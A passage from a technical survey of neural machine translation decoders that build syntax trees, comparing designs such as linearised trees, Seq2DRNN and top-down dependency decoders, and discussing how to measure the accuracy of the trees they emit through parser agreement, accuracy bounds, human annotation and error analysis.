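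Other differences suggest that the trees changed how the model translates. Its attention patterns indicate that it moved words further from their German order than the baseline did. It also used more relative pronouns, as in "several cameras that are all priced", than the baseline did. Human translators used fewer too, so this looks like a side effect of the training format and may not be an improvement. When the model wrote the first opening bracket, its attention consistently went to the main verb of the German sentence or to a structural mark such as a question mark. Aharoni and Goldberg took this as a sign of planning. The pattern is suggestive, but they did not test whether the attention at that step affected the words that followed.

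Dependency trees fit this format less easily, because a head belongs in the middle of its dependents. Le, Martinez and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Sequence to Sequence Neural Machine Translation by Utilizing Syntactic Dependency Information*, solved the problem by placing each head among its dependents in sentence order. By their method, "She ate an apple" becomes roughly

{root {nsubj she } ate {dobj {det an } apple } }

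The model has to choose the subject role before it writes "she" or the verb that "she" depends on. SD-NMT, by contrast, can label an arc only after writing both words. A linearised tree may therefore help the model choose a word for a role, whereas SD-NMT's tree describes the roles of words already written.

Le and colleagues trained their French-to-English model on parses from the Stanford Dependency Parser. It raised BLEU over the baseline from 19.31 to 20.88 when training sentences had at most 50 words, and from 16.97 to 19.37 when the limit was 80. They present the larger gain of 2.40 points as a benefit for long sentences. But both models scored lower with the 80-word limit, even though it gave them more training data, so part of that gain reflects the baseline's decline.

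They also computed BLEU with the labels and brackets left in, got 42.76 and 43.41, and suggested that the model predicts labels well. Brackets are frequent and follow regular patterns, so they would raise BLEU even if many attachments were wrong. The researchers left measuring the accuracy of the trees to future work.

### Stronger baselines and dummy tokens

The advantage of linearised trees shrank when the baseline improved. In *Multi-representation Ensembles and Delayed SGD Updates Improve Syntax-based NMT*, Saunders, Stahlberg and colleagues (2018) trained transformers on a million Japanese-English sentence pairs from the corpus Wu and colleagues had used. They took trees from the Ckylark parser and compared several output formats.

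| Output of the transformer | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Words only (split into pieces) | 28.9 |
| Linearised tree | 28.4 |
| Shorter encoding of the same tree | 28.7 |
| Words with part-of-speech tags | 29.1 |

Writing a full tree lowered the score by up to half a point, and the plain transformer scored three points more than SD-NMT had on this corpus. Long outputs need different training. When Saunders and colleagues made each update from eight batches of data instead of one, the model with the shorter tree encoding improved from 25.6 to 28.7, and the plain model from 27.2 to 28.9. A comparison using one batch per update would have made trees look much worse than they are. The two kinds of model were also somewhat complementary, since combining one of each gave 29.4, compared with 29.2 for two plain models.

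Brackets lengthen the output, which gives the network more steps of computation per word. Neither of the 2017 papers on linearised trees tested whether the additional steps alone would help. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, using English language models that work with the same kind of bracketed text but do not translate. They trained models with one billion parameters on plain text, on text with brackets, and on text with meaningless pause tokens between the words. The bracketed model that did best on ordinary tasks had every closing bracket doubled, and the model with two pauses after each token used about as many steps. Both syntax tests in the table measure whether a model's probabilities follow the rules of English grammar.

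| Training text | Average accuracy on 11 tasks | BLiMP (syntax) | SG (syntax) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 53.20 | 79.65 | 88.01 |
| Brackets, closing ones doubled | 55.88 | 80.98 | 89.00 |
| Two pauses per token | 55.80 | 80.36 | 86.59 |

On ordinary tasks such as answering questions, the pauses helped as much as the trees. The trees helped more on both syntax tests, though only slightly more on BLiMP. In models a tenth of the size, shuffling the brackets among the words lowered the BLiMP score from 80.95 to 67.77, below the 70.77 of plain text, so the position of the brackets matters for grammar. If the result about pauses carries over to translation, some of the BLEU gains of 2017 may have come from longer outputs. Better grammar would be a more specific sign than a higher BLEU score that the model had used the tree.

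### Building phrases before words

Gū, Shavarani and Sarkar (2018), in *Top-down Tree Structured Decoding with Syntactic Connections for Neural Machine Translation*, abandoned left-to-right order. Their decoder, Seq2DRNN, starts at the top of a constituency tree and completes each level before it begins the next. For the tree of "Jane had a cat." above, it would produce

1. the sentence node S
2. NP, VP and the full stop
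3. "Jane", "had" and a second NP
4. "a" and "cat"

The model generates the outline of the sentence, including the full stop, before it writes "Jane". At each node, it first predicts whether the node has children and whether another sibling follows it. It then predicts the node's label, which is a phrase type or a word.

The prediction combines two recurrent networks. One runs down from the root through the node's ancestors, and the other runs from left to right through its siblings. If a is the state of the first and f the state of the second, the node's state is

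h = tanh(U₁f + U₂a)

Every version of this decoder has to build a tree to translate. The tree determines which earlier results enter each calculation, so a different tree would connect the words differently. The decoder also gets information from the source sentence through attention.

In the basic design, the model chooses "cat" with access to the labels S, VP and NP and to the sibling "a", but not to "Jane" or "had", which are outside its phrase. To address this weakness, Gū and colleagues added syntactic connections, or SynC. The first word or phrase inside a larger phrase inherits its parent's sibling state, so the model has a record of the preceding noun phrase when it chooses "had". SynC also adds a recurrent network over the words generated so far.

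The Stanford Parser supplied the training trees, and the model needs no parser afterwards. With 226,572 German-English sentence pairs from transcribed talks, the results were:

| Model | BLEU | RIBES |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recurrent model | 22.83 | 81.5 |
| Seq2DRNN | 23.53 | 80.4 |
| Seq2DRNN with SynC | 25.36 | 82.6 |

The tree alone raised BLEU by 0.70 but made word order slightly worse. SynC added another 1.83 points. SynC both restores ordinary word history and adds connections along the tree, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed to that gain.

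Gū and colleagues also tested the model on the small news collections. With SynC it scored 17.21 for German, 12.11 for Czech and 12.96 for Russian. These scores are 0.05 to 0.80 points above NMT+RNNG and 0.46 to 1.08 points above linearised trees. The researchers copied the rival scores from the original papers, whose networks and training differed, so gaps of this size do not show which way of using a tree is best.

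### Building heads before dependents

Kondo and colleagues returned to dependency trees in 2026 with a decoder that also works from the top down. They wanted to translate long sentences better, especially sentences longer than any in the training data. The decoder predicts the part of speech of a head, then generates the head's dependents on the left, the head word itself, and its dependents on the right. It applies the same procedure to each dependent, so the words come out in sentence order.

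The decoder keeps a stack of unfinished tasks. The LEFT, RIGHT and SIBLING tasks are to generate another node of the tree, the WORD task is to generate the word at the current node, and an empty symbol ends a task. The paper's example sentence starts with "Until" and has "is" as its root.

| Step | Current task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start) | VBZ, a singular present-tense verb, for the root |
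| 2 | LEFT | IN, a preposition or conjunction, for the root's leftmost dependent |
| 3 | LEFT | empty, because this dependent has none of its own on the left |
| 4 | WORD | Until |
| 5 | WORD | empty, because the word is complete |
| 6 | RIGHT | RB, an adverb, for the first dependent to the right of "Until" |

The model sets the main verb's number and tense, singular and present, before it writes "Until", but it writes the verb "is" only after everything to its left. A single recurrent network processes all the tags, words and empty symbols, and also receives a vector for the current task at each step. It does not combine finished phrases into single vectors, though Kondo and colleagues suggest this as a next step.

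For training, the researchers parsed the English sentences with the Berkeley Neural Parser and converted its constituency trees into dependencies. On Romanian-English news, the top-down model scored 34.17 BLEU, and a transformer without trees scored 33.93. They also grouped sentences from another corpus by the number of verbs in the Romanian. The transformer scored 0.42 points higher on sentences without a verb, and the top-down model scored 0.04 to 0.99 points higher on the other groups. Only the largest difference, for sentences with seven verbs, exceeded the variation across five random samples of test sentences.

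The paper states that the top-down model handles sentences beyond the training length much better, but its tables break scores down only by data set and number of verbs, not by sentence length. Even a clear gain could come from either the trees or the recurrent network, since the baseline is a transformer and there was no recurrent baseline without trees.

Kondo and colleagues do not score the trees, either by UAS or by agreement with a parser. They could not use LAS, because the decoder outputs parts of speech and arcs but no arc labels. They leave open how much the translations depend on the accuracy of the training trees.

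The table below compares these designs with NMT+RNNG. The last column refers to the tree the model builds itself. All the designs use a teacher parser only to prepare training data.

| Design | Order of generation | Information from the tree available for the next word | Tree needed to translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMT+RNNG | Words from left to right, each arc after both its words | None | No |
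| SD-NMT | Words from left to right, each arc after both its words | Top two words on the stack and their outer dependents; past actions, through attention | Yes |
| Aharoni and Goldberg's linearised trees | Left to right, each phrase label before its words | All earlier brackets and phrase labels | Yes, as part of the output |
| Le and colleagues' linearised trees | Left to right, each relation label before its word | All earlier brackets and relation labels | Yes, as part of the output |
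| Seq2DRNN | Top down, one level at a time | Phrases that contain the word, and its left siblings | Yes |
| Seq2DRNN with SynC | Top down, one level at a time | The same, plus phrases further to the left | Yes |
| Kondo and colleagues' decoder | Part of speech of the head, left dependents, head word, right dependents | All earlier tags and empty symbols, and the current task | Yes |

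## Scoring the trees when no correct tree exists

A decoder may need its tree to translate even when that tree is wrong. Researchers usually check a tree by comparing it with a gold tree, but a translation model produces new sentences, which nobody has annotated. A gold tree for the human translation in the test set would not help, because the model seldom produces the same words. For one Chinese sentence in Wu and colleagues' test data, the human translation ends "will they continue with the project", and SD-NMT's ends "can we continue to work". Both are acceptable, but a list of heads for the words in one ending can't be used to score the other.

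Researchers have four substitutes to choose from.

| Method | Sentences | Source of the correct trees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a reference parser | The model's own translations | Another parser | The parser makes mistakes, and the model may share them |
| Retraining the same architecture as a parser | Annotated sentences | Existing gold trees | The test is on a different network from the one that translates |
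| Forcing the decoder through annotated sentences | Human translations | Existing gold trees | The model did not choose the words |
| Annotating a sample by hand | The model's own translations | New gold trees | Skilled labour is expensive |

### Agreement with a reference parser

Wu and colleagues ran a stand-alone dependency parser on 360 of SD-NMT's English translations and treated the parser's trees as correct. Against those trees, SD-NMT's own trees scored 94.96% UAS and 93.92% LAS. About 19 words in 20 had the same head in both sets of trees, and where the heads matched, the labels matched 99% of the time.

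The researchers selected the 360 translations using heuristics to keep out ill-formed text. Both the Chinese sentence and its translation had to be 20 to 30 words long and contain no placeholders for unknown words. The score for all translations would probably be lower, since these rules excluded long sentences and sentences with unknown words, which are likely to have more mistakes. But it might not be, because the rules also excluded short, easy sentences.

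More seriously, the reference parser may also have been the teacher parser. The training trees came from an in-house parser based on a design in Zhang and Nivre's (2011) *Transition-based Dependency Parsing with Rich Non-local Features*. Wu and colleagues call the reference parser "our stand-alone dependency parser", which suggests it was the same program, but they do not say so. If it was, the score measures how well SD-NMT learned to imitate its teacher, and a mistake copied from the teacher would count as a correct arc.

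For Seq2DRNN, Gū and colleagues took both the training trees and the reference trees from the Stanford Parser. They also trained separate versions of the network on gold trees from the Penn Treebank and tested them on other sentences from the same treebank.

| Model | Unlabelled F1 against the Stanford Parser | Labelled F1 against the Stanford Parser | F1 on gold trees, separate test |
|---|---|---|---|
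| Seq2DRNN | 96.90 | 91.66 | 89.4 |
| Seq2DRNN with SynC | 96.16 | 90.48 | 89.9 |

The Stanford Parser scores only 87.04 against gold trees made by linguists. Seq2DRNN's labelled trees therefore match the Stanford Parser's more closely than the Stanford Parser's match the linguists'. This doesn't show that Seq2DRNN is the better parser, because copying the Stanford Parser's mistakes would also raise its score.

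Agreement is also a poor way to rank models, because each model is scored on its own translations. Simpler English is easier to parse, both for the model that produces it and for the reference parser. SynC lowered labelled agreement by 1.18 points, although it improved the translations and slightly raised the score on gold trees.

### What agreement implies about accuracy

An agreement score does set limits on accuracy if one also knows how accurate the reference parser is. Let

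- a be the share of words for which the emitted tree and the reference parser have the same head,
- p be the share for which the reference parser's head is correct, and
- t be the share for which the emitted head is correct.

Assume that each word has exactly one correct head, and let x be the share of words for which the two heads match and are correct. Then t is at least x. The two heads differ for a share 1 − a of the words, and the parser is wrong for a share 1 − p. Even if these never overlap, x is still 1 − (1 − a) − (1 − p), so

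t ≥ a + p − 1

The emitted head can be correct in only one other case, when the parser is wrong and the emitted head differs from the parser's. The share of words for which both conditions hold is 1 − a − p + x, so t is at most 1 − a − p + 2x. Since x cannot exceed either a or p, this gives

t ≤ 1 − |a − p|

If a = 0.95 and p = 0.90, then out of 1,000 words the parser gives 900 the correct head, and the emitted tree differs from the parser on 50. In the worst case, all 50 differences are mistakes on words the parser got right, and the tree has 850 correct heads. In the best case, all 50 correct parser mistakes, and it has 950. True accuracy is therefore between 0.85 and 0.95.

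The two limits are always 2(1 − max(a, p)) apart. Replacing the parser in this example with one that is right 95% of the time would raise the range to 0.90–1.00 but not narrow it.

Values near the bottom of the range are more plausible when the reference parser was also the teacher. If the decoder differs from the parser as often on words the parser gets right as on words it gets wrong, true accuracy in the example is between 0.855 and 0.860. Differences are probably more common on hard words, where the parser also makes more mistakes, which would raise the figure somewhat. But to reach 0.95, the decoder would have to be right every time it differed from its teacher, even though its training rewards it for copying the teacher's mistakes.

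For SD-NMT, p is unknown. Zhang and Nivre's parser found 93.5% of heads in newspaper text annotated in the Stanford scheme, whose labels also appear in SD-NMT's published example. If p is 93.5%, SD-NMT's true UAS could be anywhere from 88.5% to 98.5%. If the reference parser was right about only 85% of heads in machine translations, the range would be 80% to 90%, below the agreement score of 94.96%. If all the trees have about the same number of phrases, the same limits apply to F1, and Seq2DRNN's true labelled F1 could be anywhere from 79 to 95.

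Two parsers can agree with each other more often than either is correct. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) ran the Turbo and RBG parsers on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English, which trained students also annotated from scratch. The parsers chose the same head for 90.76% of words, but only 87.29% of Turbo's heads and 87.19% of RBG's were correct. Someone who knew only the agreement rate and RBG's accuracy could have concluded only that Turbo's accuracy was between 78.0% and 96.4%.

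The parsers also made many of the same mistakes. Both could have been right about at most 87.19% of words, so they chose the same wrong head for at least 3.57%. That is more than a quarter of RBG's mistakes, even though Berzak and colleagues had picked parsers with different training algorithms. Both parsers had learned from the same annotated collection. A decoder trained on a parser's output is even more likely to share that parser's mistakes.

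### From single words to whole trees

A reader who uses a tree as an explanation looks at the whole sentence, and most sentences can contain a mistake even when the score per word is high. If errors were independent, the probability of getting all 25 heads right in a 25-word sentence would be the per-word accuracy raised to the 25th power.

| Accuracy per word | Average number of wrong heads | Trees with no wrong head |
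|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.75 | 1.7% |
| 90% | 2.5 | 7.2% |
| 95% | 1.25 | 27.7% |
| 98% | 0.5 | 60.3% |

In practice, errors are not independent. When one of Eriguchi's trees made "magnetization" the root instead of "estimated", both words got the wrong head. Some sentences are also harder than others. Errors therefore tend to cluster in some trees, leaving more trees perfect than independent errors would.

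Zhang and Nivre's results show roughly how large this effect is. Their parser got 93.5% of heads right, and it got every head right in 52.1% of sentences. If errors were independent, a sentence of about 24 words, the average in that test set, would be completely right about 20% of the time. Some of the difference comes from short sentences, which are easy to get completely right, rather than from clustering. Similarly, Seq2DRNN with SynC had an F1 of 89.9 in the gold-tree test and produced a perfect tree for 50.89% of sentences.

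With 95% accuracy per word, the share of perfect trees could in principle be anywhere from 0% to 95%, so researchers should report it separately. If half of the 25-word trees are perfect at that accuracy, the other half have 2.5 wrong heads on average. A reader looking at one of these trees can't tell from the accuracy score whether it is perfect.

### How parsers cope with faulty sentences

The limits above depend on the reference parser's accuracy on machine translations, but published accuracy figures usually come from text that people wrote and edited. *An Evaluation of Parser Robustness for Ungrammatical Sentences* (Hashemi and Hwa, 2016) tested eight parsers on 10,000 faulty sentences by learners of English and 10,000 machine translations from French, each with a human correction.

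Hashemi and Hwa had no gold trees for the faulty sentences, so they ran each parser on both the faulty and corrected versions and treated its tree for the corrected version as the standard. They ignored arcs connected to a word that appears in only one version, and computed F1 on the rest. Their example compares "I appreciate all about this" with "I appreciate all this". The faulty sentence has five arcs, counting the one from ROOT, and three of them involve "about". The other two also occur in the corrected sentence's tree, so precision is 2/2. The corrected sentence has four arcs, so recall is 2/4 and F1 is 0.67.

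These are the results for the seven parsers that they trained on the Penn Treebank:

| Parser | UAS on newspaper text | Robustness F1, learner English | Robustness F1, machine translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malt | 89.58 | 93.05 | 76.26 |
| Mate | 93.16 | 93.24 | 77.07 |
| MST | 91.17 | 92.80 | 76.51 |
| Stanford neural parser | 90.70 | 93.15 | 74.18 |
| SyntaxNet | 93.04 | 93.24 | 76.39 |
| Turbo | 92.84 | 93.72 | 77.79 |
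| Yara | 93.09 | 93.52 | 73.15 |

The eighth parser, Tweebo, was designed for Twitter. When Hashemi and Hwa trained all eight on a small collection of annotated tweets, the parsers' scores on machine translation ranged from 71.54 to 81.87, and SyntaxNet scored highest.

Machine translations were harder to parse than learners' sentences mainly because they contained more errors. About half of the learners' sentences contained a single error, while more than a quarter of the translations needed at least ten edits. On translations with only one error, every parser trained on the Penn Treebank scored above 90. Errors close together lowered scores more than scattered ones. For translations with three errors, Yara scored 91.5 when the errors were at least six words apart and 79.1 when they were at most one word apart.

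These scores measure stability, not accuracy. A parser that makes the same mistake in both versions loses no points, and a correction that rewrites half the sentence may change the right analysis of the remaining words. So a score of 76 does not mean that p is 0.76. Also, at least one of the two collections of translations came from statistical systems, which preceded neural translation and produced less fluent English. But the results make it unsafe to assume that a parser's accuracy on newspaper text carries over to translations, and this applies to SyntaxNet, the teacher for NMT+RNNG, as well.

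A badly garbled sentence may have no correct tree. Baradaran Hashemi's (2018) doctoral thesis, *Robust Parsing for Ungrammatical Sentences*, points out that parsers produce well-formed trees even for sentences where no such tree is appropriate. It proposes breaking these trees up and keeping only the fragments that make sense. The same applies to trees emitted by a translation decoder, which may look well-formed even when the translation is not a sentence.

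### Better referees in 2025 and 2026

Parsers have improved since these experiments. Matsuda, Ma and Asahara (2025), in *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format Improve the Dependency Parsing*, fine-tuned general language models to write a tree as a table, first giving each word's part of speech, then its head, then its label. The best model, Google's Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, scored 95.5% UAS and 94.1% LAS on the English Web Treebank, a collection of annotated web text, compared with 93.4% and 91.5% for UDPipe 2.0, a conventional neural parser. The fine-tuned models had the highest LAS in all 17 languages tested. The researchers found no sign that the models had already seen the heads and labels of the English test set.

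Language models that have only seen a few examples in the prompt are less reliable. Afridi, Ali and Passarotti (2026), in *POS-Signature Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Dependency Parsing*, tested two open models from 2024 and 2025 on the English Web Treebank. With three examples chosen for similar grammar, the better model reached 82.1% UAS and 73.2% LAS. Stanza, a parser trained for the task, scored 90.7% and 88.0% under the same rules. (These rules exclude punctuation and count finer distinctions between labels, so the scores are not directly comparable with Matsuda and colleagues'.)

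Newer commercial models have come closer to trained parsers in Arabic. In *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models*, Adel, Alhafni and Habash (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash ten similar annotated sentences with each test sentence. It reached 88.2% LAS, compared with 89.3% for the best trained parser, but fell to 78.3% without the examples. When it had to split raw text into words itself, it sometimes added words that were not in the sentence, so anyone using such a model to score trees should check that its words match the translation's.

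Results are much weaker in languages with few annotated texts. *AfriSUD* (2026), a study of nine African languages, reports averages of 73.0% UAS and 59.2% LAS for Gemini 3.1 Pro when given five examples. Matsuda and colleagues' multilingual model scored 53.5% LAS in Turkish, which was not among its training languages.

For English, then, a fine-tuned language model would be a better reference parser than those of 2017. It might not be independent of the teacher parser, though. If both were trained on the same annotated sentences, they may share mistakes, as Turbo and RBG did. If they were trained on different collections, they may follow different annotation conventions. A tree in the Stanford scheme would lose points against a Universal Dependencies parser at every prepositional phrase, so the researchers would have to convert one format into the other first.

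The parser would also need testing on translations. *CAIT* (2026), which presents parsers for child-adult conversations, reports that all the parsers trained on such conversations did substantially better than ready-made ones. Even if the parser were 95.5% accurate on translations and the emitted trees agreed with it on 95% of heads, the trees' true accuracy could be anywhere from 90.5% to 99.5%.

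An independent parser would be most useful for detecting imitation. Researchers could collect the words to which it and the teacher parser assign different heads, and count how often the decoder's choice matches each parser's. If it nearly always matched the teacher's, the decoder's high agreement score would mostly reflect copying. Gold annotations for those words alone would then show how many of the copied arcs are wrong.

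### Sentences that already have gold trees

The second and third methods avoid reference parsers. Gū and colleagues' separate test is an example of the second. The network read a complete English sentence and wrote its tree, after training on linguists' gold trees from the Penn Treebank. Its F1 of 89.4, or 89.9 with SynC, was a little below the 92.4 that Dyer and colleagues first reported for their RNNG, so the architecture can parse reasonably well. But the score is hardly any evidence about the trees that accompany translations, because the translation model started from a German sentence and learned from the Stanford Parser's trees.

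Forced decoding would test the translation model itself. Researchers would give it a source sentence whose human translation has a gold tree. Each time the decoder selects SHIFT, a program would replace the model's word with the next word of the human translation. The model would still choose the parsing actions, and the researchers would compare its tree with the gold one. The same test would work for a model that writes linearised trees, which would choose at each step between a bracket and the next word of the human translation. Seq2DRNN would be harder to force, because it fixes the outline of the sentence before it writes any words.

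Suitable sentences are available in PUD, a part of Universal Dependencies that contains the same sentences with trees in 21 languages. *On the feasibility of dependency parsing of non-human sequences* (Ferrer-i-Cancho, Hobaiter and colleagues, 2026) used this collection. It includes English, as well as Chinese, Japanese, German, French, Russian and Czech, the source languages of most of the decoders described so far. Using PUD would let researchers score all the models on the same English sentences and compare the results directly.

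In forced decoding, the model parses human translations that it might never have produced itself. After a few words to which it assigns low probability, its hidden state could be unlike any that occurs in normal translation, and its parsing might suffer. But human translations also lack the garbled passages that make some machine translations hard to parse. The score could therefore be higher or lower than the model's accuracy on its own output.

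### Agreement between human annotators

Only human annotation can provide gold trees for the model's own translations, and human annotators disagree too. Berzak and colleagues measured this disagreement on 300 newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank. For each sentence, two students with months of training wrote analyses from scratch, and two others each reviewed one of them.

| Comparison | Text | UAS | LAS |
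|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators, before review | Newspaper | 93.07 | 88.32 |
| Two annotators, after review | Newspaper | 94.17 | 90.33 |
| Turbo and RBG parsers | Learners' essays | 90.76 | 87.34 |
| SD-NMT and its reference parser | Selected translations | 94.96 | 93.92 |

Agreement between annotators sets a practical limit on accuracy. If two careful teams give different heads to 6% of words, a model that scores 97% against one team's trees has learned that team's habits as well as English grammar. Berzak and colleagues note that better guidelines and more training for annotators could raise this limit. Parsers can also exceed it by learning the habits of a particular collection, which may help explain the 95.5% score on the English Web Treebank.

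SD-NMT agreed with its reference parser more closely than the annotators agreed with each other, by 0.8 points in UAS and 3.6 in LAS. The two comparisons used different texts, so the exact gaps shouldn't be given too much weight. But a model that had learned to reproduce that parser's choices would probably agree with it this closely on labels.

The tree that annotators are given to correct also affects a parser's score. In the experiment on learners' essays, some students corrected a parser's tree and others corrected a tree that a person had made, without knowing which kind they had. Turbo's UAS was 87.29% against the human-made trees, but 91.86% against the corrected versions of its own. More than a third of its apparent errors disappeared because reviewers tended to accept the tree they were given. Turbo also scored higher, at 88.65%, against corrected versions of RBG's trees than against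 the human-made ones. Where the human-made trees and the corrected Turbo trees had different heads, another student who did not know their origin preferred the human-made version 64% of the time.

Checking an emitted tree by eye carries the same risk. Eriguchi and colleagues looked at a tree and judged it "mostly correct", but fewer than half of its heads were right when counted by the thesis's own conventions.

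### A sound evaluation

A reliable evaluation would start with a random sample of all the model's test translations, including long ones and ones with unknown words. Annotators would build their trees without seeing the model's tree or any parser's output. They would follow the convention of the training trees, so that the model does not lose points for attaching prepositions the way those trees do. Two people would annotate each sentence independently, and others would review their work. Annotators could mark a sentence as having no sensible analysis, and the researchers would report how often that happened.

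Berzak and colleagues suggest a procedure that takes less work, in which people review the arcs on which several parsers agree and annotate only the rest from scratch. It is better suited to creating training data than to scoring a decoder's trees. A decoder is most likely to have copied the mistakes that parsers share, and reviewers who see those mistakes before making their own judgment may accept them.

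The researchers would then score the emitted trees, the teacher parser and an independent parser on the same sentences. They would know a, p and t directly and no longer need the limits. They could also check the words on which the decoder and its teacher differ. If the decoder were right more often than the teacher on those words, it would have learned something about the sentence that the teacher's trees did not contain, perhaps from the source sentence. Agreement scores alone cannot show this, because every departure from the teacher lowers them, even a correct one.

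UAS and LAS should come with the share of perfect trees and a breakdown by sentence length. Even random guessing scores higher on short sentences. Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues calculate that a random tree over n words gets an average of 2/n of its links right if direction is ignored. UAS counts direction, which halves the figure to 1/n, or 10% for a 10-word sentence and 4% for a 25-word one.

An evaluation should count a word as wrong if the model gives it no head, as Afridi and colleagues did. They estimated the margin of error by drawing 10,000 random samples of whole sentences from their test set and recomputing the score each time. Resampling single words would make the margin look too small, because errors cluster within sentences.

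The sample would not have to be large. Three hundred sentences of 24 words contain 7,200 heads. At 90% accuracy, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.7 points if errors were independent. Clustered errors might double that margin, but the estimate would still be far more precise than the ten-point range implied by SD-NMT's agreement score.

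## The kinds of errors in the trees

An accuracy score does not show which kinds of errors the trees contain. Eriguchi and colleagues name only one error for NMT+RNNG. They write that in the tree for "The transition temperature has not been realized over 120 K", the relation between "The" and "transition" should not be "pobj". That label marks the object of a preposition, such as "sofa" in "on the sofa".

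### The "pobj" error

The arc is also wrong, although their remark suggests that only the label is. The parsing actions in Eriguchi's thesis show that the arc makes "The" the head of "transition". In the correct analysis, both words depend on "temperature", with "transition" as its noun modifier (nn) and "The" as its determiner (det).

| Step | Model's action | Model's new arc | Correct action | Correct new arc |
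|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SHIFT The | | SHIFT The | |
| 2 | SHIFT transition | | SHIFT transition | |
| 3 | RIGHT-ARC (pobj) | The → transition | SHIFT temperature | |
| 4 | SHIFT temperature | | LEFT-ARC (nn) | temperature → transition |
| 5 | SHIFT has | | LEFT-ARC (det) | temperature → The |
| 6 | LEFT-ARC (nsubj) | has → temperature | SHIFT has | |
| 7 | LEFT-ARC (prep) | has → The | SHIFT not | |

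The model went wrong at step 3, where it applied RIGHT-ARC when it should have shifted the next word. This took "transition" off the stack, so that word could no longer get its correct head. "The" was still on the stack, and the model could have attached it to "temperature" at step 5. Instead, it shifted "has" and then attached "The" to that verb with the label "prep".

Together, the labels "pobj" and "prep" show that the model analysed "The transition" as a prepositional phrase, as if the sentence began "In transition, temperature has". Changing "pobj" to "det" would not repair the tree, since "transition" would then be the determiner of "The".

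### Errors by form

The thesis gives the actions for two trees, which together contain 23 words and punctuation marks. By the thesis's convention, 4 of these have the right head and label, 5 have the right head but the wrong label, and 14 have the wrong head. The table shows an example of each kind of error. The first three examples come from these two trees, and the others illustrate attachments that parsers often get wrong.

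| Form | Phrase | Mistaken analysis | Correct analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | the critical current | "critical" is a noun modifier of "current" | "critical" is an adjective modifying "current" |
| Wrong head | The transition temperature | "transition" depends on "The" | "transition" depends on "temperature" |
| Wrong root | was estimated from the magnetization measurement | the root is "magnetization" | the root is "estimated" |
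| Prepositional phrase | see a girl with a telescope (the viewer has the telescope) | "with" depends on "girl" | "with" depends on "see" |
| Coordination | reviewed a paper on magnets and a report | "report" is coordinated with "magnets" | "report" is coordinated with "paper" |
| Clause | foreigners to Venezuela who attack the government | "attack" depends on "Venezuela" | "attack" depends on "foreigners" |

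The last three errors also involve wrong heads, but unlike with the "pobj" error, everything inside the misplaced phrase can be correct. A single wrong arc moves the whole phrase, and the result is often a possible reading of the words.

The papers on these decoders give overall scores or a few examples at most, and no published study appears to classify the errors in a larger sample of emitted trees. Wu and colleagues' agreement scores show only that SD-NMT differed from its reference parser on heads far more often than on labels alone. For more detail, one has to look at studies of ordinary parsers.

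In *Parser Showdown at the Wall Street Corral*, Kummerfeld, Hall and colleagues (2012) objected that researchers judged constituency parsers mainly by one F1 score, which doesn't show what kinds of linguistic errors remain, and they classified the errors instead. Kummerfeld's program for this, *berkeley-parser-analyser*, is public, and a later study applied the method to Chinese. Researchers could use the program on the constituency trees from Seq2DRNN or on linearised trees if they first obtained gold trees for the translations.

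In *Characterizing the Errors of Data-Driven Dependency Parsing Models* (2007), McDonald and Nivre compared two dependency parsers on 13 languages. MaltParser builds a tree one greedy action at a time, while MSTParser searches for the best tree as a whole. They had similar overall accuracy but made different errors. MaltParser did better on short sentences, but its accuracy fell relative to MSTParser's as sentences got longer, because one early mistake can cause others. MSTParser was far more precise on long arcs. In *Analyzing and Integrating Dependency Parsers* (2011), McDonald and Nivre set out to use this kind of analysis to build better parsers.

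NMT+RNNG and SD-NMT build trees much as MaltParser does, and without access to later words. They probably share its weakness on long arcs, although SD-NMT's beam search should reduce the damage from early mistakes. Long arcs matter for explanation because some of them link a verb to a distant subject, and SD-NMT's tree should help the model track such links.

A recent error analysis comes from Inostroza, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *A Joint Multitask Model for Morpho-Syntactic Parsing*. Their parser, built on a pretrained multilingual language model, had the best results in a competition covering nine languages. They counted how often it confused one label with another, averaged over the languages. The ten most common confusions add up to 206 errors per language, including these:

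| Correct label | Parser's label | Average number of errors |
|---|---|---|
| obl | nmod | 67 |
| nmod | obl | 63 |
| obj (object) | nsubj (subject) | 11 |
| nsubj | obj | 9 |
| nsubj | root | 8 |

The first two rows account for 130 of the 206. In Universal Dependencies, obl marks a noun phrase that modifies a verb, and nmod marks one that modifies another noun. "Telescope" is obl if the speaker used it to see the girl and nmod if the girl was holding it. Many of these label errors are therefore probably attachment errors too, though Inostroza and colleagues also point to borderline cases. Subject and object were confused much less often, in 20 of the 206. The trees in this competition left out articles, auxiliaries and prepositions, so the counts do not show how often a parser gets those wrong.

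Inostroza and colleagues also found that when their parser chose a wrong head in Czech, the right one was usually one to three words from the dependent, and the parser tended to choose one further away. Eriguchi's trees more often have the opposite error. They contain 12 words with a wrong head, excluding two for which either the correct or the emitted head is ROOT. Seven of the 12 heads are too near, four are too far away, and one is at the right distance but on the wrong side. One would expect this of a parser that attaches words before it has the whole sentence, but the sample is tiny.

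### Errors by cause

Some errors come from the teacher parser. Htut, Cho and Bowman (2019), in *Inducing Constituency Trees through Neural Machine Translation*, trained German-English decoders without showing them any trees and compared the results with the Stanford Parser's trees. In "a climate neutral tree", the Stanford Parser wrongly grouped "neutral" with "tree" first. One decoder correctly grouped "climate" with "neutral", but scored lower because its tree didn't match the parser's. This example led Htut and colleagues to test their models on expert-annotated sentences as well.

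That decoder was trained without example trees, but a decoder trained on the Stanford Parser's trees, like Seq2DRNN, would pick up the wrong grouping from this phrase. Running the parser on the translation is one way to check for copying. If the parser makes the same mistake, the decoder probably copied it, though both may also go wrong independently on a hard phrase.

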